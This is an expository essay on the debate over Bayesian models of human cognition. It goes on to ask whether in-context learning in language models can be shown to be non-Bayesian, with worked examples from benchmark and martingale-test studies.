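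## What did critics say of Bayesian models of human thinking, and what was the reply?

Between 2011 and 2017, psychologists argued about what it means to call human thinking Bayesian. Critics complained that researchers could adjust Bayesian models to fit almost any behaviour, and that the models ignored how the mind works. Defenders answered that a Bayesian model describes a problem people face and its best solution, without specifying the mental steps people take to reach it.

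### Predictions from measured priors

To build a Bayesian model of cognition, a researcher specifies a problem, uses probability theory to work out the best answer, and compares that answer with what people do. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) applied this method to ordinary guesses. They asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how long an 18-year-old man will live, how much a film will earn in total if it has taken \$10 million so far, and how long a pharaoh will reign if he has already reigned for 11 years.

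Let $t$ be the amount so far and $T$ the total. If one is equally likely to come across a life, a film or a reign at any point in its course, the likelihood of $t$ is $1/T$ for every total of at least $t$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(T \mid t) \propto \frac{p(T)}{T} \qquad (T \ge t) ,$$

and the best guess is the median of this distribution, the value that the true total is as likely to exceed as to fall short of.

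Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the priors $p(T)$ from records, including the earnings of 5,302 films, a table of life expectancy and the reigns of 126 pharaohs. The shape of the prior determines the form of the best guess. Film earnings follow a power law, $p(T) \propto T^{-\gamma}$, because most films earn modest sums and a few earn enormous ones. The probability that the total exceeds $s$ is then $(t/s)^\gamma$. Setting this to one half gives the best guess, $s = 2^{1/\gamma}\,t$. The multiplier for real films is about 1.5, so the best guess for a film that has taken \$40 million is a total of about \$60 million.

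The lengths of reigns follow a different curve, $p(T) \propto T e^{-T/\beta}$. The $T$ in the prior cancels the $1/T$ in the likelihood, so the median is $t + \beta \ln 2$. With the historical value of $\beta$, 9.34, the best guess is that a pharaoh will rule for about 6.5 more years, however long he has already ruled. Life spans follow a bell curve around 75, so the best guess is near 75 for a young man and a few years above 96 for a man of 96.

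The students' median guesses for life spans, film earnings, film running times, poem lengths and the terms of members of Congress were indistinguishable from these best guesses. Their guesses for pharaohs' reigns had the right form but were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 undergraduates how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median answer was 30 years. That median implies a $\beta$ of 17.9, so the best guess adds 12.4 years instead of 6.5, which matches the students' guesses well.

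Griffiths and Tenenbaum also asked about time spent on hold to a ticket office. Researchers disagree about how such waits are distributed, so they looked for the prior that best fitted the guesses. It was a power law, under which the predicted total wait is about 1.33 times the wait so far. This match is much weaker evidence than the one for life spans, because a prior chosen to fit a set of guesses will usually fit them, whereas the students' guesses about life spans could have contradicted the mortality table.

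### Fundamentalism and Enlightenment

Matt Jones and Bradley Love began the dispute with *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They used "Fundamentalism" to mean the attempt to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without reference to processes in the mind or brain. They compared it with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimuli and rewards, because both relate behaviour to the environment and leave out the processes in between.

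Jones and Love also complained that Bayesian researchers seldom measured the environments to which they said the mind was adapted, and made little use of data about mental processes, such as reaction times. By "Enlightenment" they meant Bayesian work that develops alongside theories of mechanism. Love and others have since pursued this aim with detailed proposals for connecting Marr's levels of analysis.

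The first complaint doesn't apply to the life-span predictions, which rest on a mortality table. But measurements of the environment can still mislead. An early critic pointed out that people wrote the newspaper headlines John Anderson used in his work on forgetting. Journalists may stop mentioning things because people forget them, so the headlines could match memory because forgetting shaped them, rather than because memory adapted to the environment. This objection doesn't apply to the life-span predictions either, since memory doesn't affect the mortality table.

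In a commentary on Jones and Love's article, the vision scientist Barton Anderson went further and called computational-level theory a myth. He thought it rested on a misleading comparison with programming. A programmer decides what a program should do before writing it, but nobody did this for the visual system. This is a fair warning that the problem a Bayesian model says the mind is solving is the theorist's hypothesis. The hypothesis can still be meaningful, just as biologists can ask what a wing is for without supposing that anyone designed it.

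Nick Chater and colleagues, including Griffiths and Tenenbaum, replied that Bayesian Fundamentalists did not exist. They wrote that Bayesian researchers cared about algorithms, representations and neural circuits, regularly compared rival models, and so already practised Enlightenment. This was true of some researchers but not all. John Anderson's rational analysis had deliberately left the mind's structure aside, and in 2001 two other researchers proposed dropping the "endless debates" about that structure in favour of understanding the problems that organisms solve.

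### Choosing assumptions after seeing the data

Bowers and Davis published the fullest critique in 2012, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. The title alludes to Kipling's children's stories, which invent explanations for things like the leopard's spots. Bowers and Davis argued that researchers choose priors, likelihoods and utilities (the values people are assumed to place on outcomes) after seeing the data, and so can present almost any behaviour as optimal.

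One of their main cases concerns the perception of speed. Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, as in fog. In 2002 Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this illusion by a prior that favours slow speeds. Suppose that the visual system receives a noisy measurement $m$ of an object's speed, that the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with variance $\tau^2$. The best estimate is

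$$\hat{v} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, m .$$

If a measurement is 10 and the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, the estimate is 8 in clear conditions, where the noise variance is 25. In fog, where the noise variance is 100, the estimate falls to 5 because the prior gets more weight when the measurement is less reliable.

Weiss and colleagues admitted that they had "no direct evidence" for this prior and justified it by its success with the perceptual data. To improve the numerical fit, they added a function that converts image contrast into perceived contrast, again without independent support. Later experiments found that low contrast can make fast objects seem faster, the opposite of what the model predicts. Stocker and Simoncelli responded that a Bayesian model could fit such results too, with a prior that increases at high speeds.

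A short formula shows why this is so easy. When the noise is modest, the best estimate for any smooth prior is roughly

$$\hat{v} \approx m + \sigma^2\, \frac{d \log p(v)}{dv}\bigg|_{v=m} .$$

Noise lowers the estimated speed where the prior falls with speed and raises it where the prior rises. A researcher who can choose the prior's slope separately at each speed can therefore make the model predict an error in either direction. The model still rules out some results, such as an error that changes direction with contrast at a single speed, at least while the approximation holds. But a prior inferred from an illusion can't explain why people have the illusion. To explain that, someone would have to measure how fast things move in the world and find that the speeds follow the prior.

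Researchers have similar freedom in choosing utilities. In football, goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but nearly all of them jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie proposed in 2009 that goalkeepers also care about how they feel afterwards, and that conceding a goal feels worse if they stood still. Bowers and Davis found this plausible, but pointed out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers would have called that optimal too, with penalties saved as the utility. Theorists have since proved more generally that a Bayesian claim fits any behaviour if its assumptions are unconstrained.

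### Frameworks and models

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that the charge confuses a framework with a model. A framework, such as the Bayesian approach or connectionism (which builds models from networks of simple units), is a general perspective with a set of tools for building models. A model makes specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon. Experiments can refute a model, but they can't directly refute a framework, just as no single result could refute the theory of natural selection. Scientists judge a framework by whether its models lead to new predictions that experiments confirm, or need constant patching.

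Griffiths and colleagues denied that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than others. They thought the parts were easier to see, because a Bayesian modeller has to state the model's priors and likelihoods. In many network models of reading, for example, a word's resting activity rises with the logarithm of its frequency, and modellers choose the logarithm because it fits the data. In Dennis Norris's Bayesian model of reading, frequency matters because a common word is more probable before the reader has looked at the page.

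In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that they had objected to the frequent claim that Bayesian models were less flexible than others, and had never said these models were more flexible. Norris had allowed his prior to include influences besides frequency, such as the age at which people learn a word, which also affects how quickly they recognise it. But the age at which a reader learned a word doesn't by itself change how probable it is on the next page. Once the prior includes whatever makes a word easy to read, it no longer provides the reason that Griffiths and colleagues had praised.

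Both sides agreed that a framework should be judged by its productivity, which made the charge that the whole Bayesian approach is unfalsifiable much weaker. The same charge still applied to particular models. When results contradicted the model of speed perception, its defenders readily supplied a new prior, which is the kind of patching that Griffiths and colleagues count against a framework.

### Whether models at different levels compete

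Bowers and Davis also complained that researchers rarely tested Bayesian models against simpler alternatives. For the life-span question, they suggested that students might know that men live to about 75 and give that answer for any younger man. For a man of 83 or 96, the students would add a few years to his age. This rule needs no distribution of life spans, and its answers are close to the Bayesian ones. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei had already simulated guesses based on just two remembered cases each, and their simulation fitted the students' data as well as the Bayesian model did. A Bayesian model later did better than this simulation in new experiments, though Bowers and Davis considered the simulation a weak alternative.

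Griffiths and colleagues replied with Marr's example of bird flight. A physicist's model based on aerodynamics and a biologist's model based on muscles and bones both predict how birds fly, but it would be odd to reject one because the other fits better. A correct account of the mechanism should fit better anyway, since it also captures the deviations from aerodynamic predictions that the mechanism causes. Each model competes with others that address the same question, either what wings achieve (the physicist's) or how they work (the biologist's).

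The reply is sound for a researcher who makes no claim about mechanism, but Griffiths and Tenenbaum had made one. They wrote that their results were inconsistent with the view that people rely on non-Bayesian heuristics that ignore prior probabilities. A heuristic is a way of reaching an answer, so anyone who claims that people don't use heuristics has to compare them with the Bayesian model. Griffiths and colleagues added that Bayesian researchers often do make such comparisons, and cited a study of visual search that tested Bayesian models against seven alternatives. Bowers and Davis answered that they had said researchers "rarely" make these comparisons, not that they never do.

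Two experiments on movement show the value of a good comparison. In the first, people had to touch a green area on a screen quickly while avoiding overlapping red areas that carried a penalty. Their aim was close to the best possible, given how much their movements varied. But the best point to aim for always lay on an obvious line of symmetry, so people could have found it by following the line. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish optimal planning from this simple rule. The same researchers later arranged the areas so that the best point lay off the line, and performance fell sharply when it was far from the line.

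### Errors that belong to another level

The division into levels can also keep a Bayesian model's failures from counting against it. In a well-known reasoning test, people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. The correct choices are the A and the 7, since an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people don't choose the 7, and they often choose the 2.

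Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that this choice is close to optimal if people want to gain as much information as possible and assume that the things a rule mentions are rare. If As are rare, the 7 almost certainly has something other than an A behind it, so turning it over gives little information. If 2s are rare as well, finding an A behind one would be very unlikely unless the rule held.

In a related task, people judge whether a conclusion follows from an "if" statement. In an analysis of 65 such experiments, the same approach fitted the results only if the things mentioned were fairly common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people treat the statement as a conjecture in the card test and as an assertion in the other task, so different assumptions are appropriate. They added that the failed prediction would refute their theory only if "the algorithmic level has no work to do", which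 they had never assumed.

Bowers and Davis asked how anyone could refute a computational-level model if its defenders can attribute every failure to the algorithm. They also saw that this defence undermines the model's successes, because an algorithm that can change what the theory predicts might also have changed the predictions that came out right.

Griffiths and colleagues observed that one can save any scientific hypothesis by adjusting something else. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Researchers who rely on the levels need to say in advance which findings a computational theory should explain. Bayesian psychologists had done this for some kinds of data, writing, for instance, that no rational theory is likely to predict that a response takes 450 milliseconds. But the card test and its relative both concern which answers people give, and the theory was meant to explain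 those answers.

### What optimality is for

Griffiths and colleagues denied that Bayesian research usually aims to show that people are optimal. They saw working out the optimal solution as a tool for teleological explanation, which explains behaviour by its purpose. If people behave as the best solution to a problem requires, they may do so because that behaviour solves the problem. A solution can be called optimal only once the problem is specified, including what the person assumes about the world. Since the problem then determines the solution, researchers who propose a Bayesian model are making claims about the problem.

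Bowers and Davis found this hard to reconcile with the literature. Weiss and colleagues had called their article "Motion illusions as optimal percepts", and Norris had written that his model's behaviour followed entirely from the assumption that readers approximate optimal decision makers. Norris kept the claim of near-optimality even as he changed his assumptions about the problem from one version of the model to the next. Griffiths and colleagues did name one study that argued for optimality, Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study of everyday predictions. They agreed that such arguments need strong constraints on their assumptions, and that study had measured most of its priors.

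The two sides also disagreed about what an optimal solution adds once psychologists have a mechanism. People find it harder to tell two vowel sounds apart when both are close to a typical example of the vowel. Feldman, Griffiths and Morgan showed in 2009 that an ideal listener, who uses knowledge of vowel categories to correct for noise, would have the same difficulty. Bowers and Davis objected that nearly every existing theory of the mechanism was compatible with this result, so it didn't narrow the choice. Griffiths and colleagues answered that it explained why such different mechanisms all produced the effect, since each approximated the same solution. Both points are correct, because the analysis explains what the mechanisms have in common and so can't help anyone choose between them.

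Bowers and Davis also thought optimality was a poor guide to an evolved mind. Natural selection modifies what is already there and keeps whatever works better than the alternatives, so it can miss the best design. For example, three bones that reptiles used for chewing now carry sound in the human middle ear. In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells lie behind other layers of cells, which cast shadows on them, and the optic nerve leaves a blind spot where it passes through the retina. A theory of vision has to deal with the blind spot, which nobody would predict from the task of seeing.

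Bayesian theories allow for part of this, because they assume that the brain makes the best use of the signals it receives, however badly the eye produces them. Bowers and Davis asked why evolution would have perfected that stage and no other. Griffiths and colleagues replied that they start with function but don't stop there, and expect biology and evolution to contribute to a complete theory. This answers the charge that Bayesians consider biology irrelevant, but it doesn't show that function is the best place to start.

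### Who believes in Bayesian steps

Bowers and Davis distinguished methodological Bayesians, who use the optimal solution only as a benchmark, from theoretical Bayesians, who think the mind itself carries out something like Bayesian inference. They defined a Bayesian algorithm as one that stores priors as probability distributions, estimates likelihoods from incoming data, and multiplies the two for at least some competing hypotheses. Griffiths and colleagues replied that the methodological view was dominant and that theoretical Bayesians in this sense might not exist.

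They gave an example of an algorithm that approximates Bayesian inference without looking Bayesian. A person stores examples of past events and recalls those that resemble a new case. The stored examples serve as a sample from the prior, and their similarity to the new case serves as the likelihood. To predict a film's earnings, a person could recall some films that earned at least as much as this one has so far, give less weight to the biggest hits, and pick a middle value. Mozer and colleagues' simulation, which uses two remembered cases, is similar, although they had presented it as an alternative to the Bayesian model.

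Both sides also tried to explain a habit called probability matching. If 70% of the cards in a deck show an A and the rest show a B, the best policy is to guess A every time, which is right 70% of the time. Many people guess A on about 70% of trials, which makes them right only 58% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$). Bowers and Davis explained this with a simple network that repeats a guess after a success and switches after a failure. With two options, each guess copies the previous card, so 70% of the guesses are A.

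Griffiths and colleagues cited a Bayesian explanation in which people imagine one possible outcome, drawn according to its probability, and guess that. Imagining three outcomes and going with the majority would raise the success rate only to about 61%, so the extra effort brings little reward. This explanation also covers a finding that the simple network doesn't address, which is that people in some experiments match the probabilities a Bayesian would compute from the evidence, and not just the frequency of past rewards. Griffiths had also helped devise an algorithm that draws such samples by staying after a success and shifting after a failure. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that the gap between the two kinds of model might be smaller than it looked.

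Some Bayesians did make claims about mental processes. In *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, a commentary on Jones and Love, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that children have representations that work as causal models of the world, and that Bayesian inference is one way they learn them. Bowers and Davis quoted Tenenbaum, Griffiths and two colleagues, who had written in 2011 about "powerful statistical inference engines" and about pushing Bayesian models down through the lower levels. Bowers and Davis suspected that the purely methodological position would have caused far less excitement.

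The evidence from neuroscience raised the same difficulty. Griffiths and colleagues defended theories in which groups of neurons represent probability distributions, and cited experiments in which neurons combined signals from different senses according to their reliability. Bowers and Davis were surprised that anyone would defend such evidence after denying that Bayesian models make claims about the brain's computations. They also quoted two leading supporters of these theories, who in 2004 had called the neural data "almost non-existent". The critics had the stronger argument on this issue. A benchmark for behaviour doesn't need neural evidence, so researchers who cite such evidence for Bayesian models are making a further claim, which needs its own evidence.

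### Selecting the tasks and the models

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (not Bowers's co-author) argued in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* (2013) that researchers select tasks on which people do well. They also argued that researchers choose, from several equally reasonable Bayesian models, the one that fits the data.

The choice of task can determine whether a psychologist concludes that people are excellent Bayesians or not Bayesians at all. The students who guessed life spans used prior probabilities very well, but doctors often use them badly. Suppose that 0.5% of patients have a certain cancer, and that a test detects 99.5% of cases but also gives a positive result for 1% of healthy patients. A patient who tests positive has only a 33% chance of having cancer, because healthy patients are so much more common. In one study of such problems,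 95 of 100 doctors gave an answer close to the test's detection rate, as if the rarity of the disease did not matter.

One of the disputed models describes a language game devised by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman. A speaker uses a single word to pick out one of three objects, say a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a listener guesses which one the speaker means. Suppose the speaker says "blue". Someone who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object, so "blue" suggests the square. The strength of that suggestion depends on how much speakers prefer informative words. Suppose the speaker chooses a word that fits $n$ objects with probability proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, and all three objects are equally likely at the start.

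| Speaker's preference for informative words | Chance of saying "blue" for the blue circle | Chance that "blue" means the blue square |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ | 1/3 | 60% |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 1/5 | 71% |
| Always the most informative word | 0 | 100% |

For the blue square, the speaker says "blue" half the time in every case, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. All three listeners apply Bayes' rule correctly, but their answers range from mild suspicion to certainty. Frank and Goodman used the first version, which departs from strict optimality because a speaker who wanted only to be understood would always choose the most informative word.

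The first version has some independent support. If the value of a word is the information it conveys, $-\log n$, then a standard rule from the psychology of choice, that people choose options in proportion to the exponential of their value, gives $1/n$. Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) defended their approach in *Relevant and Robust*. In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis accepted a point about this model but "remain unconvinced", because Bayesian theory provides no general principle for choosing the right model in advance. Their objection also carries weight for models outside the language game. A standard rule of choice makes a model less arbitrary, but the rule comes from observations of how people choose, not from probability theory.

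### Bayesian models without optimality

Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers (2017), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited*, proposed separating two uses of Bayesian models. In one, the model sets a standard, and a match with people's behavior supports the claim that people are optimal. In the other, the model describes what people believe and how they revise those beliefs, with no claim that the beliefs are accurate or the revisions ideal. They recommended the descriptive use for much of psychology and warned that confusing the two uses had caused much of the trouble.

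The students' guesses about pharaohs were historically wrong, since they added about 12 years to each reign when the records justify 6.5. The Bayesian model still describes the guesses well, because it connects them to a separately stated belief that a typical pharaoh reigned for 30 years. Under the descriptive approach, researchers can also infer a prior from people's answers, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did for time on hold, provided they then test it on new answers. The charge of choosing priors after the fact is much weaker here, because estimating people's beliefs from their behaviour is now the stated aim.

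This comes close to accepting a criticism that Bowers and Davis had endorsed, that models with priors chosen to fit the data are "descriptive, not rational". A model whose prior comes from a mortality table explains the students' guesses by how long people live. If the prior comes from the guesses themselves, the model describes what the students believe but doesn't explain why they believe it.

Psychologists who drop the claim of optimality still need to compare the Bayesian model with simpler rivals. For example, the rule that men live to about 75, with a few years added for those who are already older, also describes the students' guesses. To choose between that rule and the Bayesian model, psychologists need a question for which the two predict different answers.

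## Can the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian be proved wrong?

Critics of Bayesian psychology complained that a theorist who chooses the prior after seeing the data can fit almost any behaviour. For language models, the problem arises even before the theorist chooses a prior, because every next-token predictor, trained or not, is Bayesian in a trivial sense.

### Why any predictor can count as Bayesian

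Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities $q$ along a sequence gives a probability for the whole sequence:

$$q(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} q(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) .$$

Multiplying a model's next-token predictions together gives a joint distribution over sequences, and the predictions are its conditional probabilities. One can treat every complete sequence as a hypothesis and its joint probability as its prior. A prompt eliminates the sequences that begin differently, Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the rest, and the posterior predictive is exactly what the model predicted. This also works for a network with random weights.

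In *Is everyone Bayes?*, a commentary on Jones and Love's article, Speekenbrink and Shanks (2011) sketched a proof of the same kind for human choices. They thought critics often called Bayesian rationality unconstrained without justifying the charge. In their example, a person guesses three times which of two options, 0 or 1, will bring a reward. She chooses 1 every time and is wrong every time. She gives a weight $v_j$ to each of the eight possible sequences of outcomes $S_j$, from $S_1 = 000$ to $S_8 = 111$. Her first guess is the best one if the last four sequences, which begin with 1, together weigh more than the first four. After the first outcome is 0, her second guess is best if $S_3$ and $S_4$ together outweigh $S_1$ and $S_2$. After a second 0, her third guess is best if $S_2$ outweighs $S_1$.

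The published correction to *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), which restores some missing "less than" signs, gives $v_j = j$ as one solution. With these weights, the sums are 10 against 26, 3 against 7, and 1 against 2. Dividing the weights by their total of 36 turns them into a prior, under which she gives option 1 a probability of 72%, then 70%, then 67%, becoming slightly less confident after each mistake.

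Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, reached a similar result in economics, for an observer who sees a person's actions but not the information behind them. If the observer doesn't know which models of the world the person considers, almost any behaviour is consistent with Bayes' rule. The rule's only testable consequence is that an event with zero prior probability can't have a positive posterior probability. Unlike Molavi's observer, researchers who study in-context learning know what information the model received. But the outcomes in the three-guess example were also known, and a suitable choice of prior still made the guesses rational.

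### Gradient descent described as inference

The same freedom lets a theorist describe a learning algorithm as Bayesian. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) again. Two steps of gradient descent on the plain squared error, from $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, give $w = 1.2$. The procedure contains no prior and no penalty. But if the noise has variance 1 and the coefficient has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, the posterior mean is

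$$\frac{8}{5 + 1/\tau^2} ,$$

which equals 1.2 when $\tau^2 = 0.6$. A researcher with only this prompt could report that the network does Bayesian inference with a prior variance of 0.6, and its prediction would bear that out.

The description no longer holds when the inputs change. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared inputs. Two steps of gradient descent cover a share $1 - (1 - 0.1S)^2$ of the distance from zero to the least-squares answer, while the posterior mean covers a share $S/(S + 1/\tau^2)$. Setting the two shares equal gives a prior variance $\tau^2$ that depends on $S$.

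| Inputs | Share covered after two steps | Implied prior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 36% | 0.28 |
| 1 and 2 | 75% | 0.6 |
| 2 and 2 | 96% | 3 |

A prior over the coefficient must be fixed before the inputs are seen, so it can't have a variance of 0.28 for one prompt and 3 for another, and no single Gaussian prior reproduces the rule. Changing the noise variance wouldn't help, because the posterior mean depends on the two variances only through their ratio, and that ratio would still have to change from prompt to prompt. The mismatch is easy to detect. If both inputs are 1 and both outputs are 2, the prior variance of 0.6 from the earlier prompt gives an estimate of 1.09, but two steps of gradient descent give 0.72.

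A theorist could still make the prior variance a function of the inputs. But that function would have to contain the step size and the number of steps, so it would amount to gradient descent in Bayesian notation. Redescribing a procedure as Bayesian is easy in one case but hard when the same prior has to fit many cases. Researchers can make the Bayesian claim testable by stating the prior in advance, by checking for consequences that a whole class of priors shares, or by inferring the prior from some of a model's answers and using it to predict others.

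### Stating the prior in advance

When the pretraining distribution is known, the theorist cannot choose the prior. When Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on coins, the training data fixed the priors, so the advantage they calculated for one transformer over another was a prediction that could have failed. Such predictions sometimes do fail. For example, Raventós and colleagues found transformers that departed from the prior over their training tasks, and called the result "non-Bayesian".

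For commercial language models, nobody can work out the prior from the training text. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, specified one instead. They defined a simple computer with five instructions, which move along a row of bits, flip a bit, and begin or end a loop. They then ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs more weight. The outputs let them calculate the exact posterior predictive under this prior.

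In one kind of task, language models saw examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and had to give the output for a new input. In the other, they saw the program's output one symbol at a time and predicted whether a 0, a 1 or the end would come next. Ozelim and Zenil measured how far the models' probabilities were from the exact posterior, relative to the distance between that posterior and a predictor that always treats 0, 1 and the end as equally likely.

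In 78 of the 81 test runs with usable probabilities, the probabilities were further from the exact posterior than this yardstick, although some models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. The exact predictor needed five examples to get every answer right, while the models averaged 62% after eight. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their probabilities were not detectably closer to the exact ones.

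These results count against the claim that the models share this particular prior, but they don't show that the models lack a prior or fail to update it. The prompts specified that one fixed program had produced the outputs, but not the computer or the weighting, and a model trained on human text could reasonably have a prior that favors other programs. Ozelim and Zenil make this point themselves and propose an experiment in which the prompt includes all of this information.

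They also selected the tasks, which weakens the claim that their reference is optimal. Every output in the continuation tasks had between three and eight symbols, yet the reference gave an average probability of 82% to the output ending after its second symbol. As a result, it predicted the actual symbols worse than the yardstick did, with a loss of 2.65 bits per symbol against 1.59. When they ignored the end symbol and scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 runs were still further from the reference than the corresponding yardstick was, but the effect was about a third of its original size.

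To reach beyond their own prior, Ozelim and Zenil use a limit on how much any Bayesian can lose. Suppose a predictor gives prior weight $w$ to a program that turns out to be the true one. That program predicts every symbol with certainty, so the predictor's probability for the whole sequence is at least $w$, and its total loss satisfies

$$\sum_{t} -\log_2 q(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \;\le\; -\log_2 w ,$$

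however long the sequence is. A weight of 1/1024 allows a total loss of 10 bits. Across 23,998 records, each of one model setup on one sequence, the loss exceeded 10 bits in 86.7% and 20 bits in 39.3%. A Bayesian with losses above 20 bits must have given the true program a weight below about one in a million.

That constrains the prior, but only mildly. Guessing uniformly among three options gives a loss of 1.58 bits per symbol, or about 14 bits over nine symbols, the longest sequence length tested. Much of the loss came from the end symbol, and without it only 26.1% of the records exceeded 10 bits. Someone who wants to call the models Bayesian can always propose a smaller weight, and Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that no finite test can exclude every prior. With longer sequences, that weight would have to be even smaller.

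They also counted how often a model lost a correct answer after seeing another example. Even a perfect Bayesian can lose a correct answer this way. Suppose the true program has a probability of 0.30 and gives the answer A, a second has 0.25 and also gives A, and a third has 0.45 and gives B. The better guess is A, at 0.55. If the next example rules out the second program, the true program's probability rises to 0.40, but B becomes the better guess, at 0.60. But once all the remaining programs agree on the answer, further examples can't change it.

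The exact predictor lost 46 correct answers and gained 406, and it recovered every lost answer by the last example. In 98 complete runs, the language models lost 6,545 and gained 13,702, and 24% of the tasks that a model had solved at some point ended with a wrong answer. A prior with many misleading programs could produce frequent reversals, so the count doesn't refute every Bayesian account. But anyone who proposes such a prior would also have to explain this second pattern with the same weights.

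### What every prior implies for exchangeable data

If data are exchangeable, swapping two future items changes nothing, so each future item has the same distribution given what has been seen so far:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \quad \text{for every } k \ge 1 .$$

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call this the martingale property. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one.) For the coin with 7 heads in 10 tosses and a uniform prior, the probability of heads is 8/12. One more toss will change it to 9/13 after heads or to 8/13 after tails. On average it stays where it was:

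$$\frac{8}{12}\cdot\frac{9}{13} + \frac{4}{12}\cdot\frac{8}{13} = \frac{104}{156} = \frac{8}{12} .$$

The same holds for any other prior over the coin's bias. With the prior that acts like fifty earlier heads and fifty earlier tails, the probability is 57/110 before the extra toss and still averages 57/110 after it. An imagined toss contains no new information about the coin, so it shouldn't move the prediction in a foreseeable direction.

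The person with the three wrong guesses fails this test. Before any outcome, her weights give option 1 a probability of 72% on the first trial, 61% on the second and 56% on the third. They also make a 1 followed by a 0 more likely than a 0 followed by a 1, by a ratio of 11 to 7. The proof worked because the weights could depend on order, which exchangeability rules out. The guesses themselves could still be rational, because someone who is sure that option 1 wins 70% of the time would make the same three. We can tell the two people apart only if we know their probabilities, including those for outcomes that never happened. With a language model, we can read off these probabilities, or at least sample from them.

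Passing the test is only weak evidence for the Bayesian account, because a clerk who always predicts the observed share of heads, here 0.7, also passes. By the clerk's prediction, one more toss would change the share to 8/11 with probability 0.7 or to 7/11 with probability 0.3, and the weighted average is still 0.7.

Falck and colleagues applied the test by having language models extend a list of data with samples from their own predictions. They usually generated 200 continuations and checked whether the average value differed between the first and second halves. They also checked how the generated values depended on one another. To decide how large a difference chance could produce, they ran the same procedure on an ordinary Bayesian model. They tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The prompts for coins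 and numbers stated that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution.

With 50 observed tosses and 25 generated ones, most models passed, but GPT-4 failed on two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 generated tosses. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated 1,000 tosses after observing 100, the results drifted steadily towards one side of the coin. Falck and colleagues put more weight on short continuations because they expected small errors to accumulate in long ones. For example, a model with a 1% chance of a slip at each toss has a 63% chance of at least one slip in 100 tosses.

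The models did worse on numbers from a bell curve with variance 1. With a true mean of −1, 100 observations and 50 generated values, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5's generated numbers varied too little, with a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the noise has variance 1 must predict a variance of more than 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented medical records, in which patients with a fever were more likely to have a disease.

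Falck and colleagues also tested how fast uncertainty shrinks. For the coin, they estimated the bias from each generated continuation and measured the spread of the estimates. The spread for GPT-3.5 was too narrow after few tosses and too wide after many. A very strong prior near the true bias would explain the narrow spread, but it would also have kept the spread narrow later. As with two steps of gradient descent, each result has a Bayesian explanation, but the explanations require different priors.

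Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, but the test should work on newer ones because it needs only generated text, not token probabilities. In July 2026, Ozelim and Zenil found that several leading companies no longer reveal these probabilities for their newest models.

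*Martingale Score* (2025) tests a related condition that doesn't require exchangeable data. It compares a model's degree of belief in a claim before and after the model reasons about it. A Bayesian's expected belief after reasoning equals her starting belief, so the starting belief shouldn't predict the direction of change. If a model usually ends higher when it starts at 70% and lower when it starts at 30%, its reasoning entrenches whatever it already favoured. The paper tests Bayesian reasoning in general, and a model could fail the test while learning well from examples.

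### Whether prompts are exchangeable

The Bayesian account doesn't require lists of coin tosses to be exchangeable under the pretraining distribution. Some lists on the internet come from real coins, but people made others up, and a made-up list may switch between heads and tails more often than a real coin would.

Suppose a predictor thinks a list of heads and tails is equally likely to come from a fair coin or from a person who switches sides 80% of the time, and the last entry was heads. The predictor's probability of heads on the next entry is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.35$. On the entry after that, the person would produce heads with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$, so the predictor's probability of heads is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.68 = 0.59$. The two predictions differ widely, so the martingale property fails even though the predictor follows Bayes'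 rule exactly.

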